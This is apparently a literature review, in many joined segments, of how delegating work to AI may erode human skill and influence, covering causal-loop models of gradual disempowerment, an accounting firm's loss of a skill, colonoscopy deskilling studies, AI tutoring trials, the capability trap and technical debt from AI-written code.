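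The summary gives directions of change and suggests indicators, but no data. Humayoon closes the first loop with the claim that falling demand makes firms automate more. This conflicts with the basic model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, in which a general fall in demand lowers a firm's profit by the same amount however much it automates, so it does not change the firm's choice. The claim needs a separate argument, perhaps that firms short of cash cut staff first.

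Humayoon also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what happens to the state. Humayoon expects it to run short of money because wages fall, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that it could prosper on AI profits and no longer need its people. Which problem a country faces depends largely on whether it can tax AI profits, and avoiding the first can lead to the second. Humayoon recommends shifting taxes from labour and consumption to capital and wealth, which would protect the budget but make the government less dependent on workers. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of trade-off a shifted burden. Redistribution can protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

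Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, starts inside government instead. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention amplify outrage, officials come under pressure to act fast, and human deliberation begins to seem too slow. Officials then delegate more to AI, lose the ability to judge its recommendations, and so delegate even more.

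outrage →(+) apparent cost of deliberation →(+) delegation →(−) institutional capacity →(−) delegation

The loop is the part that runs from delegation to capacity and back, and outrage drives it from outside. Unlike most of the loops above, it needs neither rival firms nor any loss of jobs. Sahoo also puts it into an equation. In years when human capacity goes unused,

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

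where C is institutional capacity, D is the share of decisions delegated, and δ and α are the yearly losses from delegation and disuse. With Sahoo's baseline values of 0.08 and 0.09, full delegation reduces capacity by 17 percent a year, and half of it is gone in under four years. Sahoo reports a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years with other values, and finds that ordinary safeguards only postpone it.

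This conclusion follows from the form of the equation, which has no term for hiring, training or recovery. Capacity can never rise, so changing δ and α alters only how fast it falls. The runs agree because they all share this assumption, so their agreement is not the sign of robustness that Sahoo takes it to be. The paper also reports that capacity recovers under its full package of reforms, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery. Sahoo acknowledges that the model treats outrage as given, even though people may stir it up on purpose.

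Sahoo's historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a drop from 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because the federal budget is trillions of dollars. Even if the dollar figures are correct, most of the period came before governments could delegate much to AI.

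### The links side by side

None of these works measures the delays between cause and effect across a whole society, so the delays in the table are rough judgements. The third column gives the status of each link in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

| Link | Sign | Standing | Likely delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation → pressure on rivals | + | Argued | Months to years | Moderate for firms, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas get excess automation without it |
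| Pressure on rivals → delegation | + | Argued | Months to years | Moderate for firms, weaker for states |
| Delegation → need for human work | − | Argued | Years | Mixed: some jobs go, but new tasks may replace them |
| Need for human work → bargaining power | + | Argued | Years | Moderate |
| Bargaining power → limits on delegation | + | Reconstructed | Years | Weak for AI so far |
| Delegation → share of revenue from wages | − | Argued | Years to decades | Weak: depends on whether the state can tax AI profits |
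| Share of revenue from wages → incentive to answer to citizens | + | Illustrated | Decades | Contested: rests on rentier states |
| Incentive to answer to citizens → limits on delegation | + | Reconstructed | Years | Weak: depends on what citizens want |
| AI's influence on opinion → ability to organise | − or + | Argued as − | Years | Weak, and the sign is uncertain |
| Ability to organise → limits on delegation | + | Reconstructed | Years | Weak for AI so far |
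| Wealth of AI companies → political spending | + | Argued | Months to years | Strong |
| Political spending → limits on delegation | − | Illustrated | One or more elections | Mixed, judging by the 2026 midterms |
| Limits on delegation → delegation | − | Argued | Months to years | Moderate: firms have reason to evade limits |

### What the loops have in common

On the map, weaker unions, changes in taxation, AI propaganda and corporate lobbying all act on the limits on delegation, whereas an ordinary list of risks would treat them as separate items with separate remedies. If unions can no longer defend those limits, more depends on voters, and if voters cannot organise, more depends on officials whom companies are lobbying.

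One measure aimed at the shared variable could also weaken several loops. A constitutional rule that only a person may pass a criminal sentence would stay in force even if unions, voters and officials all lost influence, so it would largely cut the four arrows that lead into that particular limit. Sahoo proposes similar constitutional protection for government money set aside for prevention. The drawback is that such rules would also be hard to repeal if they turned out to be mistakes.

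The arrow from delegation to the need for human work also feeds the loop through bargaining power, the loop through state revenue (by way of wages) and Humayoon's loop of falling incomes. If AI creates enough well-paid work for people, all three become much weaker, so evidence on whether it will bears on several risks. A ban on corporate political spending, by contrast, would break only the loop through money.

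No single firm controls the competition loop, which passes through neither of these links. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, even a large group of firms has limited power over it. If half the firms in the crowded market of the earlier example agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would cut their automation from about 70 percent of tasks to 52.5 percent, still well above the 35 percent that would be best for all firms together. The other half would stay at about 70 percent. A tax of about 35 on each automated task would bring every firm down to 35 percent. A government could impose this tax within its borders, but no authority could impose it on rival states. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

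## Evidence that reliance on automation erodes skill

Any causal loop that includes human skill assumes that people get worse at a task once they hand it over to a machine. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed account of this at an accounting firm in Northern Europe that lost the ability to do part of its own work. The researchers interviewed staff at the firm, which they call AccComp, and drew a causal loop diagram from the interviews.

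### How AccComp lost a skill and got it back

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees, some of whom keep the books for other companies. Part of that work is fixed asset accounting, which means tracking the falling value of assets such as buildings, machinery and cars. Companies in AccComp's country treat this depreciation differently in their accounts and their tax returns, and accountants have to track the difference for years. The rules change often, there is little official guidance, and people learn the job mostly by doing it.

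Doing it by hand took a lot of time, so in 2008 AccComp brought in specialised software. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software did the rest, including producing a report laid out like the official tax form. It rarely made mistakes. It could also display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely used them. AccComp sent one accountant to outside training to keep the team's knowledge current, but it only encouraged the others to go and never tested them. One accountant recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already handled the work being taught. Another pasted the software's suggested replies straight into her answers to the tax agency.

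In 2015, after about seven years, senior managers decided to move everything onto a single accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the one who had received the outside training soon left. Some months later the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old software had always recorded them, and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors and produce correct reports.

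The accountants then taught themselves the work again. They studied old client files and the software's manual, and tried to reconstruct the software's method from exported spreadsheets. Managers made workshops and outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though they remembered the period as painful.

### The four loops in the diagram

The diagram starts from how burdensome the task is. Two balancing loops can reduce that burden. The reliance loop, which the paper labels B2, works at once:

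burden of the task →(+) reliance on software →(−) burden of the task

The mindfulness loop, B1, takes longer because people need time to learn:

burden of the task →(+) careful work →(+) skill →(−) burden of the task

"Careful work" stands for what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call mindful conduction. An accountant who works this way keeps track of what happens at each step, stays current with the tax rules, and checks the results before sending them.

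The trouble comes from a side effect of the quick solution. Software that never seems to fail makes people complacent, and they stop paying attention. This is the individual skill-erosion loop, R1:

reliance on software →(+) complacency →(−) careful work →(+) skill →(−) burden of the task →(+) reliance on software

Managers became complacent too. The software saved time without any visible harm, so they saw no reason to enforce training. That gives the organisational skill-erosion loop, R2:

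reliance on software →(+) firm's performance →(+) managers' complacency →(−) enforcement of training →(+) careful work →(+) skill →(−) burden of the task →(+) reliance on software

R1 and R2 each have two minus signs, so both are reinforcing. Together with the two balancing loops, they form a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A quick fix and a slow one relieve the same symptom, and the quick fix gradually weakens the slow one. For example, if a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly, the coffee removes the reason to go to bed earlier, and the person comes to need more of it. Senge doesn't object to quick fixes if people keep up the slow one as well. AccComp could have kept its software and still made its accountants work through a few cases by hand.

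### What one firm's history can support

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, starting in November 2016, after the software was gone. Only four of the 16 had lost skills themselves, and nobody had tested them before or after. People who have just been through a crisis may misremember how much they once knew. The researchers came across the problem by accident while asking about automation in general, and they chose Senge's pattern because it seemed to fit what they had found, so the same interviews can't be used to test the diagram. Other professional accountants found the diagram understandable and relevant to their work, but that is only weak evidence that its causal links are correct.

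The AccComp case is good evidence that a competent firm can lose a skill without noticing, and that it can recover. It doesn't show how fast skills fade or how often firms lose them, since a firm that kept its skills through seven years of automation would have had no crisis to study. AccComp's recovery also depended on people elsewhere who still understood the work, including the software maker's consultants, so a whole profession that lost a skill would find it harder to get help.

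Two of the four accountants had joined at around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points of fixed assets. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count this as skill erosion, but it differs from forgetting. If skill is a stock, forgetting drains it, whereas a newcomer who never practises adds nothing to it. Refresher courses may be enough for people who have forgotten a skill, but those who never learned it need proper training. Most of the experiments on AI bear mainly on one of these two problems.

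### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those without AI in the three months after.

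The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients when working without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

AI may not fully explain such a big drop in so short a time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but those adjustments can't account for every difference between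 the two periods.

Two other details in the paper make me-too explanations of this kind more plausible.

 

Even with the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the AI helps at all, something besides skill had probably changed, although this difference could also be chance. About two-thirds of the fall in unassisted detection came from the five women in the group, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The women's initial rate was unusually high, and an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one regardless of what happens in between.

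*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill. A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

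| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse in the last phase than in the first. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below this interval, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies measured different outcomes.

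Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is taken away. A Japanese study casts some doubt on this. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study followed 53 endoscopists for three years, during which some examinations used AI and others didn't. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. However, three more years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian result may have a simpler explanation. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

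The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse therefore comes from one study with serious confounders, and the two larger studies didn't find the effect. In all three, the tool marked things on a screen while the doctor still did the examination. A system that did the whole job would take away far more practice, and these studies provide little evidence about how that would affect skill.

### Do learners fail to acquire skill?

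The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned them to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with their textbooks and notes, a second had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version of the chatbot with safeguards to protect learning.

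Bastani and colleagues found that after students lost access to an ordinary chatbot, their grades were 17 percent lower than those of students who had never had one. They found that the students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". A version with safeguards avoided most of this harm. The sessions covered part of that semester's curriculum, so the lower grades probably reflect material the students hadn't learned more than material they had forgotten.

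*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers wanted larger samples than some earlier studies had used, including Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they had to solve three more problems alone. A control group did the same problems without AI throughout. Participants in both groups could skip problems.

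| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who got their answers from the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest before anyone saw the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

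How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and those who said they had not used the AI solved 89 percent. But people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked for less help.

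Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, but the AI group missed practice that the control group got, and may also have tried less hard because there was no penalty for skipping a problem. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might fade by the next day or build up over years of daily use. Their results therefore can't provide the yearly rate of skill loss that a simulation of the loop would need.

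AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with others who had trained without it, and reported that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. This is weak evidence because the study had only six endoscopists, but it is consistent with the results for the Turkish safeguards and for the people who asked GPT-5 for hints, where learners seem to do better when the AI leaves them most of the work.

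### Does lower skill lead to more delegation?

The evidence so far concerns the effect of delegation on skill. The loop is reinforcing only if lower skill also makes people delegate more, and there is much less evidence for that.

AccComp provides weaker evidence for R1 than its diagram suggests. The software did nearly all the fixed asset work from the start, so reliance had little room to grow as skills faded. The best evidence came after the software was gone, when the struggling accountants pleaded for automatic fixed asset functions in the new system, as R1 predicts. But their managers made the decision and at first refused, because they thought accountants should know this work themselves. Once the managers saw that skill was low, they increased training, which is a balancing response. They later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps while monitoring skills more closely.

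The Norwegian trial offers some indirect support. AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists but not the experienced ones, so less skilled people may have more to gain from delegating. But in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, initial skill did not predict how people used the AI. The reported changes imply that those who later asked for answers had solved about 76 percent of the pretest, and those who did not use the AI about 78 percent. The pretest had only three easy questions, though, so it could have missed real differences.

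*The Cognitive Divergence* argues that people now delegate ever smaller tasks to AI. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, they mostly used it for essays, code and difficult questions. Within about 30 months, they were using it for two-sentence emails. Because AI became better and easier to use, this would have happened even if nobody had lost any skill. The paper also cites Anthropic usage data in which the heaviest users were mid-to-high-wage knowledge workers, who are not among the least skilled workers. It acknowledges that no study has yet followed the same people through several years of AI use while measuring their abilities.

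People's beliefs about their own skill may matter more than the skill itself. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that anyone deciding whether to delegate needs an accurate sense of what they can do themselves. AccComp's accountants didn't have one. They did not know what they had forgotten until the software was gone, so their lost skill could not have been a conscious reason to rely on it more. A better diagram would put confidence between skill and delegation:

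skill →(+) confidence in one's own skill →(−) delegation

The first of these arrows could be very weak for as long as the AI keeps working.

Delegation could also reinforce itself without any loss of skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers start to find unaided work slow and tiresome, which makes them more likely to ask the AI next time. Their experiments didn't test this, because participants couldn't use AI on the final problems.

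A direct test would randomly assign workers to practise with or without AI for several months, then let all of them choose how much to use the same AI at the same price. If those who had practised with AI delegated more, and retraining reduced their delegation to the level of the other group, that would be good evidence that losing skill leads people to delegate more. If retraining made no difference, habit would be the more likely explanation.

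### Trainees and the supply of experts

A profession can lose skill even if none of its members forgets anything, because experienced members eventually retire. Their replacements usually start on simple tasks, which are often the easiest to give to AI. Experts become scarce years later if trainee posts disappear as a result, or if firms stop training people because they expect AI to do the work. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a firm that pays to train people may lose them to a rival. Firms under pressure to produce more have a further reason to cut training, which can lead to a capability trap.

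Studies from 2026 disagree about whether AI has already reduced employment among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (reported in Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible.

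Job figures are also an imperfect guide to the supply of experts. A law firm could hire as many trainees as ever but have them spend their days approving contracts that an AI had drafted. Ten years later, few of its lawyers might be able to draft a difficult contract themselves.

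## The capability trap and AI assistance

A firm can let its skills decline even when everyone there knows it will need them later. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined why so many companies adopt a proven method for improving their work and then drop it. They found that pressure for output keeps companies from maintaining their capabilities. Output later falls, which increases the pressure. They call this the capability trap. They studied factories and product development, but something similar could happen wherever people use AI to save time now and get less practice as a result.

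### Four loops around one target

In the model, performance depends on how long people work and how capable their process is. For example, a factory's usable output per day is the hours worked times the usable units per hour. Working 20 percent longer might raise output by 20 percent, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a better process raises the output of every later hour.

Capability is a stock that grows with time spent on improvement and shrinks as machines wear and procedures go out of date. Building it takes a few months for something simple, such as the yield of one machine, and several years for something as complex as product development.

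Managers who miss a target can push people to work harder. This is the Work Harder loop, B1:

performance gap →(+) pressure to work →(+) time spent working →(+) performance →(−) performance gap

They can also ask people to improve the process, which is the Work Smarter loop, B2:

performance gap →(+) pressure to improve →(+) time spent on improvement →(+) capability →(+) performance →(−) performance gap

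Both loops are balancing. B1 works the same day, while B2 is slow and some improvements fail. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, though, they can only work more by spending less time on improvement. That closes two further loops. The Shortcuts loop, B3, explains why skipping upkeep is tempting:

performance gap →(+) pressure to work →(−) time spent on improvement →(−) time spent working →(+) performance →(−) performance gap

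This loop is balancing too, since a machine that nobody stops for maintenance really does produce more that week. The Reinvestment loop, R1, begins with the same decision but runs through capability:

performance gap →(+) pressure to work →(−) time spent on improvement →(+) capability →(+) performance →(−) performance gap

This loop is reinforcing. It can help a firm, because a plant that improves has a smaller gap to close and more time for further improvement. But in most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, the gap grew and left less time for improvement.

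### Better before worse

Repenning and Sterman simulated a hypothetical process twice from the same equilibrium. In the first run, people shifted time from improvement to work. Performance rose immediately, because capability had not yet changed, but later fell below its starting level. In the second run, people shifted time from work to improvement, and performance fell before settling at a permanently higher level.

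A small example produces both curves. Suppose a claims handler has a 40-hour week, spends 8 hours of it on upkeep, and settles 10 claims in each remaining hour, or 320 a week. Capability decays by 5 percent a month, and 8 hours of upkeep a week exactly replaces the loss. If C is claims per hour, u is weekly hours of upkeep and time is in months, then

dC/dt = 0.0625u − 0.05C

weekly output = C × (40 − u)

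| Weekly upkeep | Output at first | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (no change) | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 4 hours | 360 | about 280 | 180 |
| 12 hours | 280 | about 340 | 420 |

Cutting upkeep to 4 hours raises output for about five months, but by the sixth month output has slipped to about 313. If the manager then cuts upkeep to 2 hours, output recovers to about 330. This second gain lasts less than a month, after which output falls toward 95.

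The trap does not apply when upkeep is already too high. In the example, long-run output is 1.25u(40 − u), which is highest at 20 hours of upkeep, so someone who spends 30 hours a week on training and maintenance would produce more both now and later by cutting back to 20.

### Why managers learn the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often miss this pattern because they learn the opposite from experience. In their example, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Its manager thinks people are slacking and puts pressure on them. They gain two hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and the other four by skipping training and maintenance, which they do without the manager seeing. Output rises by six hours' worth, so the manager overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three.

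When capability declines months later, the manager has no reason to connect it with the earlier pressure, so people seem to have slacked off again. Psychologists call blaming a person's character for what the situation caused the fundamental attribution error. Repenning and Sterman call their version self-confirming, because acting on the mistake produces evidence for it. Workers make this worse when they hide their shortcuts. At one firm, engineers nicknamed the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated how far along they were. Managers who discover this conclude that they need to watch people more closely.

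Promotion can also entrench the habit. Firms notice people who rescue late projects but not those who prevent delays, so they may end up with senior managers who are good at handling emergencies and expect them to happen.

### Evidence from factories and refineries

The theory rests on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from telecommunications to oil. The most detailed is in Repenning and Sterman (2002), *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, which draws on 64 interviews with 56 people at a division of an American carmaker. The same executive led two improvement programmes there. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one day. The other was supposed to speed up product development, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had made a material difference to their job. (The 2002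 diagram splits some loops and numbers them differently.)

Repenning and Sterman attribute the contrast to delays. Improvements in the factories produced results within months, which freed time for more improvement, but a development project took over three years, so engineers did the extra work without seeing any benefit. This is plausible, but they were explaining two outcomes they already knew. The development programme also began with computers too weak to run the new design software, which would have hurt it regardless of the delays. The interviews on attribution are also open to interpretation, because managers blamed undisciplined engineers, engineers blamed their workload, and each group had a motive for its answer.

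The firms that escaped the capability trap first accepted a temporary decline in performance. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, built a system dynamics model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game that let staff experience the temporary decline in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that joined the programme, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants were not assigned at random, so the ones that joined may have been better run to begin with.

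Ledet later took the game to a British Petroleum refinery in Lima, Ohio. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. BP had announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, but in 1998 another company bought it for $215 million and kept it open. The threat of closure may have helped, since the employees who stayed had a strong reason to make the refinery succeed.

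A brief effort is unlikely to get an organisation out of the capability trap. *How to Save a Leaky Ship* (Lyneis and Sterman, 2016) applies the theory to spending on sustainability. It concludes that an organisation has to invest enough, for long enough, to cross a threshold beyond which better performance pays for further investment.

There is much less evidence outside industry. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, extends the idea to foster care, schools, prisons and health care. It states that empirical work has focused mainly on manufacturing and petrochemicals, and presents its examples as a reason for further research.

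### Translating the model to work with AI

The translation below is a reconstruction. It treats human skill as the capability at stake and AI output as the shortcut.

| Factory model | Work with AI |
|---|---|
| Time spent working | Time spent turning out finished work, much of it drafted by AI |
| Time spent on improvement | Unassisted practice, careful review and the training of juniors |
| Capability | What people can do and judge for themselves |
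| Erosion of capability | Forgetting, retirement and changes in the work |
| Shortcut | Passing on AI output without working through it |
| Performance gap | The target minus what the team delivers |

A software team might adopt an AI tool and finish an extra six hours' worth of work per person each week. Perhaps two of those hours come from faster drafting and four from reviewing less and no longer explaining things to juniors. The manager credits the tool with all six and raises the target. Two years later, when faults pile up and no junior is ready to replace a departing senior, the manager can easily blame the juniors.

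The accountants who forgot how to handle fixed assets had become complacent, but a team can fall into the capability trap without complacency. Everyone on the team may worry about losing their skills and still skip practice because a deadline is close.

Repenning and Sterman predicted in 2002 that the capability trap would be most likely where improvement takes a long time to pay off, where many other things change in the meantime, and where people have little slack. AI-assisted work often meets all three conditions. Training a junior takes years, the tools change every few months, and a firm that buys AI to save money is unlikely to let workers keep the time it frees up. The trap is therefore worth looking for in such work, though meeting these conditions doesn't show that anyone is in it.

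### Technical debt from AI-written code

Researchers have modelled this most directly in programming. Technical debt is the extra work that today's shortcuts in code will require later. In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) compare the work of cleaning up the code to a loan's principal, and the time that everyone loses to messy code in the meantime to the interest. They interviewed people ranging from junior developers to chief information officers. One senior developer described something very close to R1: "No one fixes the technical debt, which then causes more fires", and the fires leave no time to fix the debt. Others said they had to "sneak in" repairs because their managers rarely approved time for them.

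A conference abstract by the same researchers, Anderson, Parker and Tan's *Generative AI and Software Quality Dynamics*, describes their simulation. Its main stocks are the software services that a firm earns money from and the technical debt in its code. Debt slows developers down, and because they then write less, they also create less new debt:

technical debt →(−) speed of development →(+) new debt →(+) technical debt

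The second loop is reinforcing, because developers who work in tangled code take more shortcuts:

technical debt →(+) new debt →(+) technical debt

AI increases debt in two ways. It lets developers write more code, which would add debt even if quality stayed the same, and, under the model's assumptions, it also increases the debt per unit of code. Debt leaves the stock when developers clean up code or when a service becomes obsolete.

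With moderate use of AI, the simulated firm earns more over the long run. With heavy use, technical debt grows until quality and revenue collapse. Short projects can tolerate more AI because they end before the debt does serious harm, while projects built on old code can tolerate less. The best level of AI use is also lower for junior developers than for senior ones because juniors create debt faster, even though they may get more help from AI at first. Firms can keep the benefits if developers spend much more of their time reducing debt than the industry norm of less than 20 percent.

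When Anderson and colleagues computed the most profitable path over time, the firm used AI heavily at the start, cut back as debt built up, and used it heavily again near the end. They call this final surge "profit-taking", and it occurs because the model stops counting profit at a fixed date, so the firm can ignore debt that falls due afterwards. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has a similar incentive.

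These results depend on how much extra debt AI creates. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis by the company GitClear that found eight times as many duplicated blocks of code in 2024 as in 2020. They also cite a Google report that associated a 25 percent increase in AI use with a 7.2 percent decrease in the stability of software releases. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and both reflect tools from 2024 or earlier. One engineer complained that AI could not see what the existing code was like. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the extra debt per change may now be much smaller. In the simulation, AI that is better at cleaning up code offsets only part of the debt it generates. If AI removed more debt than it added, the case for limiting its use would mostly disappear.

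The model also leaves out half of the translation above, because it can show code getting worse but not developers losing their ability to write it. The modeller sets developers' skill as an input, so juniors don't become seniors and seniors don't forget what they know.

### What a team knows together

In *AI-human learning systems* (2025), Patrick Figge, Edward Anderson and Kyle Lewis simulate how a team learns when some of its knowledge belongs to individuals, some is shared, and some is in the AI. Shared knowledge includes knowing who is good at what and how the parts of a project fit together. The paper builds on a line of work that includes Anderson and Lewis's *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems* (2005). That earlier model covers individuals and groups that learn by doing, and accounts for too much specialisation and for the group knowledge lost when staff leave.

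According to McCombs School of Business' *AI*, a summary from Anderson's university, the newer simulation covers five years. With typical settings, a team's productivity rises to 12.5 times its initial level, starts to fall after six months, and three years later is only about three times the initial level. AI helps people get better at their own jobs, but they become so specialised that they struggle to explain their work to one another. Shared knowledge then shrinks, which also slows individual learning. In *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Anderson adds that shared knowledge can also shrink because AI takes over the tasks through which a team used to build it.

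After five weeks, the simulated team was losing shared knowledge faster than it gained it. Productivity kept rising for several more months, so a manager watching output would have seen nothing wrong.

The simulated gain of 12.5 times is harder to believe, since the experiments that Anderson and colleagues cite found that AI made programmers only 20 to 55 percent more productive. Part of the simulated rise must come from the team's ordinary learning, so the shape of the curve deserves more weight than its height. The team also ends up three times as productive as when it began, so whether AI harmed it in the long run depends on how much it would have learned without AI.

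This decline differs slightly from a capability trap because specialisation alone can cause it, even if nobody cuts upkeep in response to a missed target. A company whose productivity rises and then falls after it adopts AI could therefore be in a capability trap, have technical debt, or have a team that no longer understands its own project. These problems call for different remedies. More time for cleaning up code would help with the debt, but might do little for a team whose members need to swap jobs for a while or talk to one another more.

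### Where the analogy fails

Maintenance usually interrupts production in a factory, but workers often maintain their skills by doing their jobs. A programmer who writes code by hand, for example, is also practising. Handing that work to AI removes the practice even if the firm doesn't cut training time. Human skill can therefore erode without a performance gap or pressure, and a manager who only guards against cuts to training would miss it.

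Unlike overtime, AI can also free up time. A team that finishes early could spend the saved hours on practice and mentoring, which would make R1 run as a virtuous cycle. Repenning and Sterman found that leaders of successful programmes often deliberately reinvested the time saved by improvements in further improvement. But cost-cutting could undo this. Du Pont's programme lost momentum when the company cut staff, and a firm that uses AI to reduce headcount would be making the same choice.

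The biggest difference is that the shortcut may supply the missing capability. Working late doesn't make a machine more reliable, but an AI system can review code, write documentation and teach a junior, and next year's system will probably do all of this better. Suppose a team completes ten tasks an hour, six from its members' skill and four from AI. If the human part falls to three while the AI part grows to nine, the team completes twelve. No performance gap opens, so managers have no reason to increase the pressure through R1.

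That may be a good outcome for the firm, but it is less reassuring for anyone concerned with human leverage, because the people in this example have lost half their ability while the firm is doing better than ever. The original trap hurts performance, which eventually gives managers a reason to look for the cause. Here, managers would discover the lost ability only if the AI failed or became unavailable, when the team would complete three tasks an hour instead of six.

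*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar problem across a whole society. Better AI can improve people's decisions today while reducing their incentive to do the learning that sustains shared knowledge.

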